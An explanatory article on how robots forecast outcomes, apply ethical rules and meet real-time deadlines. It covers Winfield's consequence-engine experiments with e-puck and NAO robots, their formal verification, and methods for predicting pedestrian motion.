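# How robots can predict outcomes, judge them ethically and act in time

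## What a robot must do before it can act well in time

A robot that works near people, in a care home or a warehouse, often has to choose an action while those people are moving. The choice is partly ethical if it affects whether somebody is harmed, and if the harm is seconds away, the robot has to decide before it happens. Work on this problem draws on robotics for ways to forecast motion, on machine ethics for ways to make machines' behaviour meet moral standards, and on real-time computing for ways to make programs produce answers by a deadline.

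### Predict, evaluate, act

The process has three steps. First, the robot takes a description of the present situation, such as where people and objects are and how fast they are moving, and predicts the outcome of each action open to it, including standing still. A rollout is one simulated run of an action and what follows from it. Second, the robot evaluates each action by applying an ethical standard to its predicted outcome. The verdict is either a number for how bad the outcome would be or a ruling that excludes the action. Third, the robot turns the verdicts into a command to its motors or loudspeaker. It then repeats the process with new sensor data, several times a second if the hardware allows.

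Robohub's talk outline, *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges*, describes a robot that generates its possible next actions, tests each in an internal model and evaluates how safe the consequences are. The controller then inhibits the unsafe actions, and the robot's usual selection mechanism chooses among the rest. The outline calls the extension from safety to ethics surprisingly easy, since the same machinery can look for the action that would minimise harm. That may well be true of the architecture, but it doesn't settle how good the forecasts are or where the ethical standard comes from. *Towards an ethical robot*, by Winfield, Blum and Liu, reported an early version of this design, which ran on small e-puck robots in 2014.

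Designers can also put the evaluation last, as a check on an action that another part of the system has already proposed. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes such a check for a robot arm. The check estimates ethical risk from the meaning of the intended task and does not sense hazards in the surroundings, so its estimate depends more on what someone has asked the arm to do than on where bystanders are.

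### Deadlines and time budgets

Suppose a person is walking at 1.4 metres per second towards an open stairwell 4.2 metres away. They will reach the edge in 4.2 ÷ 1.4 = 3.0 seconds. A nearby robot needs 0.3 seconds to measure the person's position and speed, and 1.2 seconds to roll into their path. That leaves 3.0 − 0.3 − 1.2 = 1.5 seconds to decide what to do.

| Time | What happens | Person's distance from the edge |
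|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Sensing begins | 4.2 m |
| 0.3 s | Sensing ends, computing begins | 3.8 m |
| 1.8 s | Last moment to start moving | 1.7 m |
| 3.0 s | The person reaches the edge | 0 m |

The deadline is the latest moment a robot can start an action and still change the outcome that matters. Here it comes at 1.8 seconds, well before the fall, because a robot that sets off later arrives too late. The time budget is the time left for computing after allowing for sensing and movement, which here is the 1.5 seconds between the second and third rows of the table.

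The prediction horizon is how far into the future the robot forecasts. If it is too short, the robot can make the wrong decision even when it has time to spare. For example, a forecast made at the first moment that reaches only 2 seconds ahead shows the person 2.8 metres further on, unharmed and still 1.4 metres from the edge. The robot would therefore predict no more harm from standing still than from stepping in.

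Each action has its own deadline, so a robot that has run out of time for its best option may still have time for a worse one. If a warning takes 0.8 seconds to say and take effect, the robot can start it as late as 2.2 seconds, when it is too late to block the way.

The robot also has to predict its deadline. If the person is actually walking at 2.0 metres per second, they reach the edge in 2.1 seconds, and the time budget shrinks from 1.5 seconds to 0.6. If rollouts take a tenth of a second each and run one after another, the robot can test only six actions instead of the fifteen it expected. It therefore has to decide how long it can think using a rough prediction, before it has done most of its predicting.

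Engineers classify real-time systems by how much lateness matters. Erickson and Anderson, in *Soft Real-Time Scheduling*, call a system hard real-time if it counts as correct only when no task ever misses its deadline. Their example is the program that moves an aircraft's rudder in response to the pilot's controls, where one miss could cause a crash. *Real-time systems*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, states the principle that a late result is wrong, however accurate it is. In a soft real-time system, a late answer loses value but doesn't make the whole system fail. For example, a video player that shows 50 frames a second has 20 milliseconds to decode each one, and if it takes longer, the picture skips.

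Erickson and Anderson survey several definitions of how much lateness a soft system may allow. One requires a program to meet at least *h* of any *k* consecutive deadlines. Another limits tardiness. If a job is due at time *d* and finishes at time *t*, its tardiness is max(0, *t* − *d*), which is zero for a job that finishes early. These definitions work well for video but badly for the stairwell, because a robot that meets nine deadlines out of ten can still be too late for a person walking towards the edge.

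Blocking the person's path is thus a hard real-time task, but the same emergency can also include a soft one. Once the person has fallen, a call for help becomes less useful with every minute that passes but is still worth making.

To guarantee that a task never misses a deadline, the designer must know an upper limit on how long it can run, make pessimistic assumptions about everything else, and usually buy more computing power than the system normally needs. That limit is fairly easy to find for a program that controls a rudder, because it does much the same work each time. But the work in a moral forecast grows with the number of people in the room and the number of things they might do next, and a complete forecast has no practical upper limit.

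### Doing nothing while thinking

For the robot at the stairwell, weighing a decision overlaps with making it, whereas someone who takes a weekend to decide can usually treat the two as separate. The robot stands still during its 1.5 seconds of computing, while the person walks another 2.1 metres. If the computation overruns, the robot keeps standing still and the outcome follows from that, although no step of the loop selected it. The robot may even have finished the rollout for standing still and rated it the worst option.

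Many tests of AI systems don't show the effect of slow decisions because the simulation pauses until the system answers. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that advance on a fixed clock. If the agent (a program built on a language model) has no action ready, the software substitutes a default. In a road-crossing game and in Snake, the default is to continue in the same direction; in a cooking game, it is to stand idle. They measured time in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model generates one after another, so that hardware speed would not affect the comparison.

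An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of a possible 1 when it had 32,000 tokens between moves, but only 0.05 when it had 4,000. In one game of Snake, the snake kept moving while the agent reasoned, so the agent followed an outdated plan and hit a wall. An agent limited to quick replies did reply in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games went from easy to hard.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) record an unfinished decision as an action, which they label NULL. They call reasoning from out-of-date observations the stale state problem, and they tried to fix it by giving the model new observations while it was still reasoning. This seems to help mainly when the model has time to use the new observations. In Snake, on the kinds of task the model had trained on, it raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94 under the mildest of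 three time pressures, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 under the harshest.

Better models have not solved this problem. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 50 game and web tasks, such as winning a live auction before the bidding closes. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped while they were thinking, but only 14% and 24% when it kept running. Slow servers explain part of the drop, but the two models still completed only 30% and 34% when the test counted a fixed amount of time per token, whatever the server's speed. Speed alone was not enough either, since one model that answered in under a second succeeded on all three attempts at just 8% of the tasks. None of these systems was a robot, so the figures don't give a failure rate for robots, but they do show that a program can know what to do and still regularly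 do it too late.

The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, one of the best-known rules for robots, makes no allowance for delay. It forbids a robot to hurt people, and also to stand by while they get hurt. The philosopher James Moor points out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that a robot applying this law thoroughly might roam the world looking for harm to prevent, or block its owner's plans because they carry some risk. A usable standard has to specify which harms a robot is responsible for preventing.

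In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) asked people in Japan and the United States about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless a repairman, or a repair robot, diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In both countries, participants blamed the robot more than the man for not diverting the train. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to imagine, and so to excuse, what the man was thinking. Of 240 Japanese participants who read about the robot, 39 rejected it as a target for moral judgement, for instance because it was "just a robot".

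The wider evidence is mixed. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports an experiment in which people blamed an AI more than a human for *acting* in a similar dilemma. In the mine story, the robot decides to leave the switch alone. These experiments did not test whether people would blame a robot as much if it ran out of time before deciding.

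### Standards for judging an outcome

The robot needs a standard for the evaluation step, and moral philosophy has three main kinds. In consequentialism, the right action is the one that leads to the best outcome. In deontology, the right action is one that respects duties and prohibitions, such as a duty never to cause a person's death, even when breaking one would do more good. In virtue ethics, the right action is what a person of good character, someone brave or kind or fair, would do in the situation.

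Ethical theories judge a robot's delay differently. For a consequentialist, a fall that happens while the robot is still computing is as bad as one that happens because the robot chose not to help. Many deontologists hold that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On that view, a robot that responds too late does less wrong than one that pushes somebody. The difference is smaller if the robot's job was to watch over the person who fell, because it then had a duty to help.

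The three ethical theories also differ in how much time they require. To judge an action by its consequences, a robot must first simulate what would happen. Some prohibitions need no simulation. For example, a robot can check a rule against grabbing people by inspecting the command it is about to send. But to check a rule against causing death, it must predict what the action would lead to. Virtue ethics provides neither a score nor a ready list of rules, and it is the hardest of the three to program.

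Builders of ethical robots have tended to focus on consequences. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield acknowledges that this is because machines can estimate them, which is an argument from convenience. He also quotes a more careful defence by the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper. She writes that any plausible moral theory gives consequences at least some weight, so a robot that estimates them takes account of one kind of moral consideration. This doesn't require claiming that the robot picks the right action all things considered.

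A last distinction is between implicit and explicit ethical agents, which Moor drew in a 2006 paper that *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* restates for general readers. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples include the device that warns pilots when they are close to the ground and the cash machine that limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor distinguishes both from full ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. His prime example of a full ethical agent is a normal adult human.

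Winfield places his own robot in the explicit class because it models the consequences of its options and compares them. He also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it follows harm-minimising rules that its programmers fixed in advance and cannot justify its decisions afterwards. Someone could fairly argue that fixed rules make it an implicit agent with a simulator attached, so the boundary is blurry, but the two designs differ in when the moral thinking happens. People do that thinking in advance for an implicit agent, which then only has to react, while an explicit agent must do part of it at run time, within the 1.5 seconds. The implicit agent's quick reaction covers only what its designers foresaw. Winfield's example is a robot that halts whenever somebody walks in front of it, which avoids running that person over but does nothing to keep them from walking into the stairwell.

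## A small robot that simulates its options before acting

Winfield and colleagues' e-puck robot tests its candidate actions in a simulator they call a consequence engine. The simulator is simple enough to explain completely. Unexpectedly, the e-puck often saved neither of two other robots heading for danger when it had time to save one.

### The parts of the engine

A tracker supplies the position and heading of the robot and of any people or robots nearby. The engine loads these into a simulator and simulates each of the robot's candidate actions in turn. It simulates the other people or robots too, because whether somebody falls depends on what both parties do. An action evaluator turns each result into outcome scores, one for each party. A separate layer, the safety and ethical logic, passes on the actions whose scores satisfy its rules. The robot's ordinary action selection then picks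 one of them.

All this runs alongside the robot's main control loop. The robot can drive without the engine, and the wheels keep carrying out the current action while the engine runs. The engine passes on its results only after it has tested every candidate, so a half-finished pass is no use.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a human both approaching a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

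| Robot's action | Robot's score | Human's score | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the human falls |

The safety and ethical logic then applies an if-then rule:

- If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, choose among the actions that are safe for the robot.
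- Otherwise, choose the action or actions with the least bad outcome for the human.

The human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they differ, the robot goes ahead and to the right, and bumps into the human before she reaches the hole. If it had used only its own scores, it would have gone left or stood still. Standing still has its own row, so the robot scores inaction like any other action. Winfield and colleagues point out that this brings the rule close to Asimov's first law, but they don't claim that an ethicist would consider the robot ethical.

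The rule never weighs the robot's score against the human's, so taken literally, it would send the robot into the hole to spare somebody a slight bump. If every action leaves the human doomed, with a score of 10, the robot looks after itself, just as it does when every action leaves the human equally safe.

### Thirty options every half second

The engine started a new pass every 0.5 seconds. Its simulator, the open-source program Stage, ran at about 600 times real time, so each pass could simulate 0.5 × 600 = 300 seconds. With a prediction horizon of 10 seconds, that was enough for 300 ÷ 10 = 30 rollouts. Winfield and colleagues left the other computing out of this calculation because it took so little time.

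They used the 30 rollouts to test places the robot could drive to. They laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal, with some of the points inside the hole. The whole arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, and covering it at the same spacing would have taken about 120 points and about 2 seconds per pass.

Scoring 30 points by hand for every situation is impractical, so the robot used potential functions, formulas that give each point on the floor a value. One function gave higher values to points near the goal. A stronger one applied only when the simulation showed another robot in danger, and gave higher values to points near that robot. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains that the robot chose the point with the highest weighted sum of these values. The if-then rule therefore defined the intended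 behaviour, and the team chose weights that reproduced its priorities.

The tests simplified the problem considerably. Stage needed more computing power than the e-puck had, so it ran on a laptop that sent commands over Wi-Fi. A motion-capture system tracked the robots' positions, so the e-puck did not have to work them out from its own sensors. The hole was virtual, a 60-centimetre square of floor that only the rescuing robot's software treated as dangerous. A second e-puck stood in for the human. The team also programmed the model of the arena in advance, so the rescuer could not have responded to changes in its surroundings.

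The engine simulated the stand-in moving in a straight line at its current speed. Real e-pucks drift, but each pass started from new measurements, and the prediction error shrank as the rescuer got closer.

The robots were also slow. In the 10 seconds that the engine simulated, the stand-in travelled 0.7 metres. The person walking towards the stairwell covers that distance in half a second, which is also the time between one pass and the next.

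### One robot to save, then two

When the rescuer was alone in the arena and the direct route to its goal led through the hole, it drove around the hole every time. Winfield and colleagues then added the stand-in and pointed it at the hole. In every run, the rescuer left its route as soon as the engine predicted a fall, got in the stand-in's way, and then continued to its goal. The rescuer could divert the stand-in without pushing it because the stand-in had infrared sensors that made it turn away from obstacles, though a person looking at a phone might not turn away so reliably.

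In *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield recounts that the team had started writing the paper when they felt it needed more than "we built it and it works just fine". They added a second stand-in, as far from the hole as the first, and ran the test 33 times.

| Stand-ins saved | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

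The rescuer thus saved at least one stand-in during about 58% of runs. In videos of the failures, it started towards one stand-in, turned almost at once towards the other, and lost so much time that it reached neither.

Slow computing doesn't explain this. By 5.7 seconds into one failed run, the rescuer had detected the danger to both robots, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance. The engine produced an answer every half second, so it had time for nine complete passes in between, but those answers didn't lead to a rescue. Its lack of memory probably contributed. Starting afresh on each pass corrected the forecast when there was one robot to save, but it also meant that the engine ignored which rescue was already under way.

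The successes depended on noise. The stand-ins never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs a pass of the engine showed one of them in danger before the other. The rescuer set off towards that one and saved it. From then on, the problem was the same as with a single stand-in, and in three runs the rescuer had enough time left to save the other as well.

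Winfield and colleagues chose not to program a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide whom a robot saves. They also wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. The first reason is a good one if a child and an adult are in danger. It is weaker for two identical robots at equal distances, where even a coin toss would save one, provided the robot stuck to the result, without implying that either matters more.

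### Fewer options on a larger robot

A grid of destinations works in an empty arena, but a robot in a kitchen has far more than 30 things it could do. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) cuts the list to five options at most. The experiment used two NAO humanoid robots, one again standing in for the human, and two small tables, one of them designated as dangerous. The ethical robot used the stand-in's gaze to infer which table the stand-in was heading for. It then considered going to either table or to one of three points along the stand-in's predicted path, and dropped any point it could not reach before the stand-in. The ethical layer ran about once a second.

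This version replaced the scores of 0, 4 and 10 with a smooth curve. If an action would leave somebody at a distance of *d* metres from the dangerous table, their safety is

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and almost 1 at 75 centimetres. If the stand-in's predicted safety is above 0.75, the value about 36 centimetres from the table, the robot rates the action by its own safety and by whether it is obeying an order. At 0.75 or below, the robot considers only the stand-in's safety. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the curve's constants arbitrarily and report that other values give similar behaviour.

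Four experiments tested whether the robot would put human safety first, obedience second and its own safety third:

- With nobody in danger and no orders, the robot abandoned its preset goal, the dangerous table, and went to the safe one.
- When the stand-in told it aloud to go to the dangerous table, it went.
- When the stand-in walked towards danger, the robot blocked its path, although this brought the robot itself closer to the danger.
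- When it had also received an order, it blocked the stand-in first and carried out the order afterwards.

The same code produced all four results, and the published plots show five runs of each experiment. The results show that the priorities work when one person is in danger and the robot has a few sensible options.

The robot also ignored small differences in desirability, enforcing the best option only if it beat the next best by at least 0.2. This prevented needless switching caused by noisy measurements. Vanderelst and Winfield never tested the rule with two people in danger, so it may not cure the wavering. If both rescues scored about the same, the layer would enforce neither.

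The short list also has a drawback. The robot never scores an option that nobody thought to propose, however good it might have been. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, observe that the NAO's ordinary controller was implicitly using ethical considerations when it proposed options to the ethical layer. It suggested points on the stand-in's path because somebody had already worked out that blocking the path would help.

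They raise a second difficulty that a faster simulator wouldn't remove. Simulating movement can show that somebody will reach a hole, but not that a robot is overriding their free will. It probably isn't enough for judging privacy within a family or among care workers either. A robot that considers such harms needs other ways to detect them.

### What the 2015 proofs covered

Experiments with robots can cover only a few situations. Model checking covers many more, because a program explores every state that a system can reach and checks whether a stated property ever fails. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied it to the consequence engine. They had to rebuild the engine in a different programming language. They also had to shrink its world to a grid of 5 by 5 squares, because a physical arena has infinitely many states.

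They wrote the ethical rule as a filter. Let *A* be the set of available actions and *S*(*a*) the total severity of what happens to humans if the robot takes action *a*. The filter keeps

{ *a* in *A* : *S*(*a*) ≤ *S*(*a*′) for every *a*′ in *A* }

and then filters what remains in the same way, using the outcomes for the robot. In the hole example, only the collision survives. If two actions were equally good for the human, the robot's own safety would decide between them, whereas the 2014 rule would have passed on both.

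The grid had a hole in the middle, with the robot and two humans along one side. The robot could move to any square in a single step, and each human had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole. Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. They did prove that if the robot registered that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that human did not fall.

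They proved this for each of the two humans, which surprised them because a robot with two people to save should sometimes have to abandon one. The proof succeeded because of a coincidence in the layout. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. From there, whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked its way to one of them. The condition about a safe path then failed for that human, so the proof never covered the dilemma that the real robot had failed to resolve.

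The same accident determined who survived. One human never fell and the other fell with a probability of 0.71875, or 23 in 32, though nobody had decided that the first should have priority. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have differed if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares. The result shows that leaving out a tie-breaking rule can let an unrelated part of the program determine the choice, although the figure doesn't predict what a real robot would do.

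In a further proof without the grid, Dennis and colleagues gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human or the robot falling, and the human or the robot colliding with something. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 for all four, and the model checker explored every one. The engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action. The checks on the other outcomes also confirmed the intended order of priorities.

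These results hold for whatever the simulator predicts, even if the prediction is wrong. They also cover only one action at a time, so, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge, the engine could take a harmless step that leaves it with only harmful options.

### Rules that people can read

A weighted sum is quick to compute but hard to explain to someone who wants to know why the robot hit them. It is also hard to verify, because the numbers can take too many values for a model checker to explore. In *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with explicit rules. They kept the rules in a separate module and translated them automatically for the model checker, because the 2015 work had shown that it is difficult to extract an accurate model from ethical code mixed in with the rest of a robot's program.

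The robot uses its rules to compare two options at a time, and prefers the one that keeps the human further from danger. If the options are equal in that respect, it prefers the one that better follows an order, and if they are still equal, the one that is safer for itself. Each comparison has a threshold, and two options that both meet it count as equal. Choosing the thresholds is therefore partly an ethical decision. If the designers require a very large distance between the robot and danger, the robot will be more inclined to protect itself.

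Bremner and colleagues also added a planner, which proposes three interception points only if all the ordinary options would bring the human too close to danger. A recorder, which they call an ethical black box, logs the options, their scores and the rules the robot applied, with timestamps. An accident investigator could use the log to reconstruct why the robot chose as it did.

They repeated the NAO experiments and report one demonstration run of each, which they describe as representative of several. In one rescue, errors in the predicted walking times made the robot arrive from the side instead of on the stand-in's path, though it still stopped the stand-in. They then added a rule that when a human is still far from danger, the robot should prefer the interception point where it will have longest to wait. With this rule, the robot picked a point nearer the danger and arrived on the path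 itself. Waiting time gives a margin for wrong forecasts, but these robots had plenty of it because the stand-in walked at about 2 centimetres per second, one seventieth of the speed of the person at the stairwell.

The team then verified the rules against their version of Asimov's laws, with the following results on a desktop computer:

| Options compared | Assumptions about the comparisons | States explored | Time per property |
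|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Unfinished | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Consistent ordering | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

A consistent ordering means, for example, that if option 1 is better than option 2, and option 2 is better than option 3, then option 1 is better than option 3. This is reasonable for distances and times, and it ruled out many impossible cases that the model checker would otherwise have explored. The long running times don't slow the robot down, because the checking is done before anyone switches it on.

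The proof, however, covers at most three options, while the robot in the laboratory compared up to five. Bremner and colleagues argue that three are enough because the planner adds three, but the two tables also stay in the comparison. Bremner and colleagues have not proved that the result extends to five options, though it may well do so, since the rules only compare pairs.

The team describe their system as the first formally verified ethical robot, and add in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory scenario. The proof covers the decision rules, not the simulator or the planner. Work on the example has continued, and *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) formalises and verifies systems including one in which a human approaches a hazard.

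Bremner and colleagues also proved that the rules always select some option, but this doesn't rule out the wavering seen in 2014. The proof relies on the consistent ordering, which they justify in their supplementary material by assuming that no two options ever tie exactly on distance or time. The proof also covers only a single decision. The e-puck could select a destination at every pass too, but it lost both stand-ins because it kept selecting a different one.

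## How robots forecast what their actions will lead to

The e-puck's engine forecast that the other robot would keep going straight at its current speed. That was good enough in an empty arena, but people turn, stop and step aside for one another. Roboticists have several ways to forecast such movements, which differ in what they can predict, how far ahead they can predict it, and how much of the available time they use.

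| Forecast | Input | Output | Typical horizon | Computing time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulation | Models of the robot and nearby objects, and an action | Movements and collisions | About 10 seconds | From far less than real time to several times more | Real motors and floors differ from simulated ones |
| Constant velocity | A person's last two positions | One straight path | 1 to 5 seconds | Almost none | The person turns, stops or starts |
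| Learned path prediction | A few seconds of movement, sometimes posture or a map | One or more paths, often with probabilities | 3 to 8 seconds | Usually under a tenth of a second | Unfamiliar places and rare behaviour |
| Learned world model | Camera images and an action | A compressed description of the next state | 1 to 15 steps | Up to many seconds per action | Errors build up from step to step |
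| Reachability analysis | A person's position and physical limits | Everywhere the person could be | Up to a second or two | Small if the limits are simple | The region grows too large to avoid |

### Simulating the physics

A physics simulator combines a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings with equations for how objects move and collide. It uses these to calculate what happens next in small time steps. Because the equations are general, it can forecast the results of actions the robot has never tried.

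How long a simulation takes depends on its level of detail. The e-puck's simulator ran hundreds of times faster than real time, but it only moved simple shapes across a flat floor. Winfield's *Robots with Internal Models* (2014) reports that a simulation of ECCE-Robot, a humanoid that imitates the structure of the human body, ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation. At that speed, simulating the 3 seconds before the person reaches the stairwell would take about 12 seconds for each action.

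Leaving out detail speeds up the simulator but widens the "reality gap", the difference between how real and simulated sensors and motors behave. Winfield suggests adjusting the detail to the perceived hazard and running the simulator only when something nearby starts to move. The robot could also slow down to gain computing time, which makes sense if the robot itself is the danger, but not if it has to reach the stairwell before somebody else does.

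He also argues that a faulty simulator can't make a robot less safe than having no simulator, as long as it can only veto actions. If it wrongly passes a dangerous action, the robot might have taken that action anyway, and if it wrongly vetoes a safe one, the robot is only more cautious than necessary. He considers these errors separately, but if both happen at once, the simulator can veto the safe action the robot would have chosen and leave it with the dangerous one.

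Physics alone also can't predict what a person will decide to do. A simulator can calculate how a runaway trolley will roll, but it needs another model to predict how the people will move.

### Assuming that people keep walking

The simplest such model is constant velocity. It takes the distance and direction a person moved between their last two recorded positions, Δ, and repeats it:

position after *n* steps = current position + *n* × Δ

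For example, if somebody moved 0.56 metres in the last 0.4 seconds, the model places them 12 × 0.56 = 6.7 metres further on after 12 time steps (4.8 seconds).

Robots can predict a pedestrian's path surprisingly well by assuming that the person will keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared this method with neural networks on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in places such as university campuses. After 4.8 seconds, the constant velocity predictions were wrong by 0.83 metres on average. The two best networks that made a single prediction were wrong by 0.91 and 0.94 metres, although they used eight past positions and the constant velocity model used only two.

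The networks erred partly because they had learned the layout of their training scenes. In most recordings people walked from side to side across the picture, but outside a hotel they mostly walked up and down it. There, the predictions of two basic networks were off by 3.12 and 6.07 metres, while predictions that assumed constant velocity were off by 0.51 metres. A robot that moves to a new building could have the same problem.

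Predictions that assume constant velocity fail when somebody turns sharply, and they quickly get worse the further ahead they extend. Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022) measured this on data from Waymo's self-driving cars in *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*. The table gives the average distance between where pedestrians were and where each model had predicted they would be.

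| Time ahead | Constant velocity | Network using the person's past movement | Network also using a map and other road users, best of six paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s | 0.24 m | 0.18 m | 0.20 m |
| 3.1 s | 0.97 m | 0.81 m | 0.87 m |
| 5.1 s | 1.97 m | 1.72 m | 1.78 m |
| 7.6 s | 3.47 m | 3.12 m | 3.05 m |

From the first row to the last, the horizon grows sevenfold and the constant-velocity model's error grows almost fifteenfold. The networks' errors are a little smaller but grow in much the same way. At about 3 seconds, the time the person needs to reach the stairwell, all three models are typically wrong by 0.8 to 1 metre. If the stairwell is a metre wide, an error that large can lead the robot to predict that the person will walk past when they will fall in, or the reverse.

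Forecasts are even less accurate when a robot has only just noticed somebody. Averaged over all horizons, the error of the network that used past movement was 0.85 metres when it had a full second of observations, and 1.84 metres when the person had come into view only a tenth of a second earlier. Watching for longer improves the forecast but leaves the robot less time to act.

The Waymo test also included no pedestrians who stood still and then started to walk, so it couldn't measure how well any model predicts that. This gap matters for care homes. A constant-velocity model never predicts that somebody will start walking, because it assumes that a person who is standing still will stay still.

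Steady walking may not be the usual case indoors. *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information in Human Motion* (2026) tested predictions of how people move during daily tasks, using 1,321 cases of steady movement, 1,547 of turning, 437 of speeding up and 790 of slowing down. The paper reports median errors because a few very large ones would distort the average. The median is reasonable for comparing methods, but preventing accidents also requires knowing how large those few errors are.

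### Predicting several possible paths

A person approaching a junction may go left or right. A model that can predict only one path may output one between the two, which nobody would take. Many learned predictors therefore produce several paths, often with a probability for each.

One way to get the probabilities is to infer where somebody is going. Suppose a person is equally likely to be heading for the stairwell or the lift, and then takes a step that is three times as likely if they are heading for the stairwell. Bayes' rule multiplies each destination's starting probability by how likely the step would be if the person were going there, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This gives the stairwell a probability of 75%. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) uses this principle and reports tests on four-legged and flying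 robots and on recorded data.

In its tests with 50 candidate goals, a forecast took between 0.26 and 1.86 milliseconds. On the largest map, increasing the number of simulated paths from 20 to 500 made the forecast six times slower and raised its accuracy only from 77.5% to 78.1%, though it also improved the probabilities. Doubling the horizon from 10 steps to 20 cut accuracy from 78% to 65% with 100 simulated paths. A shorter horizon would therefore help this kind of forecast more than a faster computer would.

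According to *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), earlier Bayesian predictors had to go through every possible state of the person, which made robots move slowly in real demonstrations. The paper's much faster method represents the possible states with a sample of points, which a graphics processor can update in parallel.

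Information beyond a person's past movement becomes more useful the further ahead a robot predicts. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020) compared a model that used only past movement with one that also used head and body posture, a map and the distance to the vehicle. The two performed almost equally well at predicting 1 second ahead, but the model with more information was much better at 2 to 4 seconds.

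Separate forecasts for several people can also contradict each other, for example by putting two people in a narrow doorway at the same time. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) compared ways to make forecasts for road users consistent. Combining separate forecasts afterwards took nearly twice as long as using a model of the same design trained to predict whole scenes. Adding more road users barely increased the time, so predicting one likely future for a crowd need not take much longer than for one person, but testing every combination of what the people might do could.

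Reported accuracy can be misleading when a model makes several predictions. Researchers often let it make 20 and count only the one closest to what happened, which a robot can't identify in advance. Schöller and colleagues tested the effect of this scoring by adding random changes of direction to a constant-velocity model. With 20 predictions, its error fell from 0.83 to 0.56 metres, slightly better than the 0.60 of Social GAN, a well-known neural network scored in the same way.

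Newer networks seem to be more accurate. Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi (2026), in *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba*, report an average final error of 0.51 metres on the same five scenes. They say this figure comes from single predictions, but a caption also mentions the best of several. If they used the best of several, the comparison with constant velocity is too favourable to their network. The network also still rounds off sharp turns.

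They also ran it on the onboard computer of a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, where it observes a person for 2 seconds and predicts the next 3. They describe this as real time but give no figure in milliseconds. The 0.51-metre error comes from positions marked on overhead video, and they didn't measure the error in the robot demonstration. The robot's own camera has a noisier view, so the accuracy of forecasts made from it is still unknown.

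### Learned world models

Path predictors forecast people, but a robot also needs to know what its own actions will do to objects that nobody has modelled for it. A world model learns this from recordings. Predicting every pixel of the next camera image would be slow, so an encoder first compresses the image *x* into a list of numbers *z*. A predictor then estimates the next list from the current one and an action *a*:

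*z*(now) = encoder(*x*), and *z*(next) = predictor(*z*(now), *a*)

The robot can look several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the predictor. Errors carry over too, so a small mistake in the first step can become a large one by the tenth. To choose its actions, the robot can compress a picture of the desired result into numbers in the same way, then search for the actions whose predicted numbers come closest to those.

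Some systems forecast only during training. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, practises on simulated sequences of about 15 steps to learn a policy, a direct mapping from situations to actions. When it acts, it only applies the policy. This is fast, but it doesn't predict what the action will lead to, so an ethical evaluator has no forecast to inspect.

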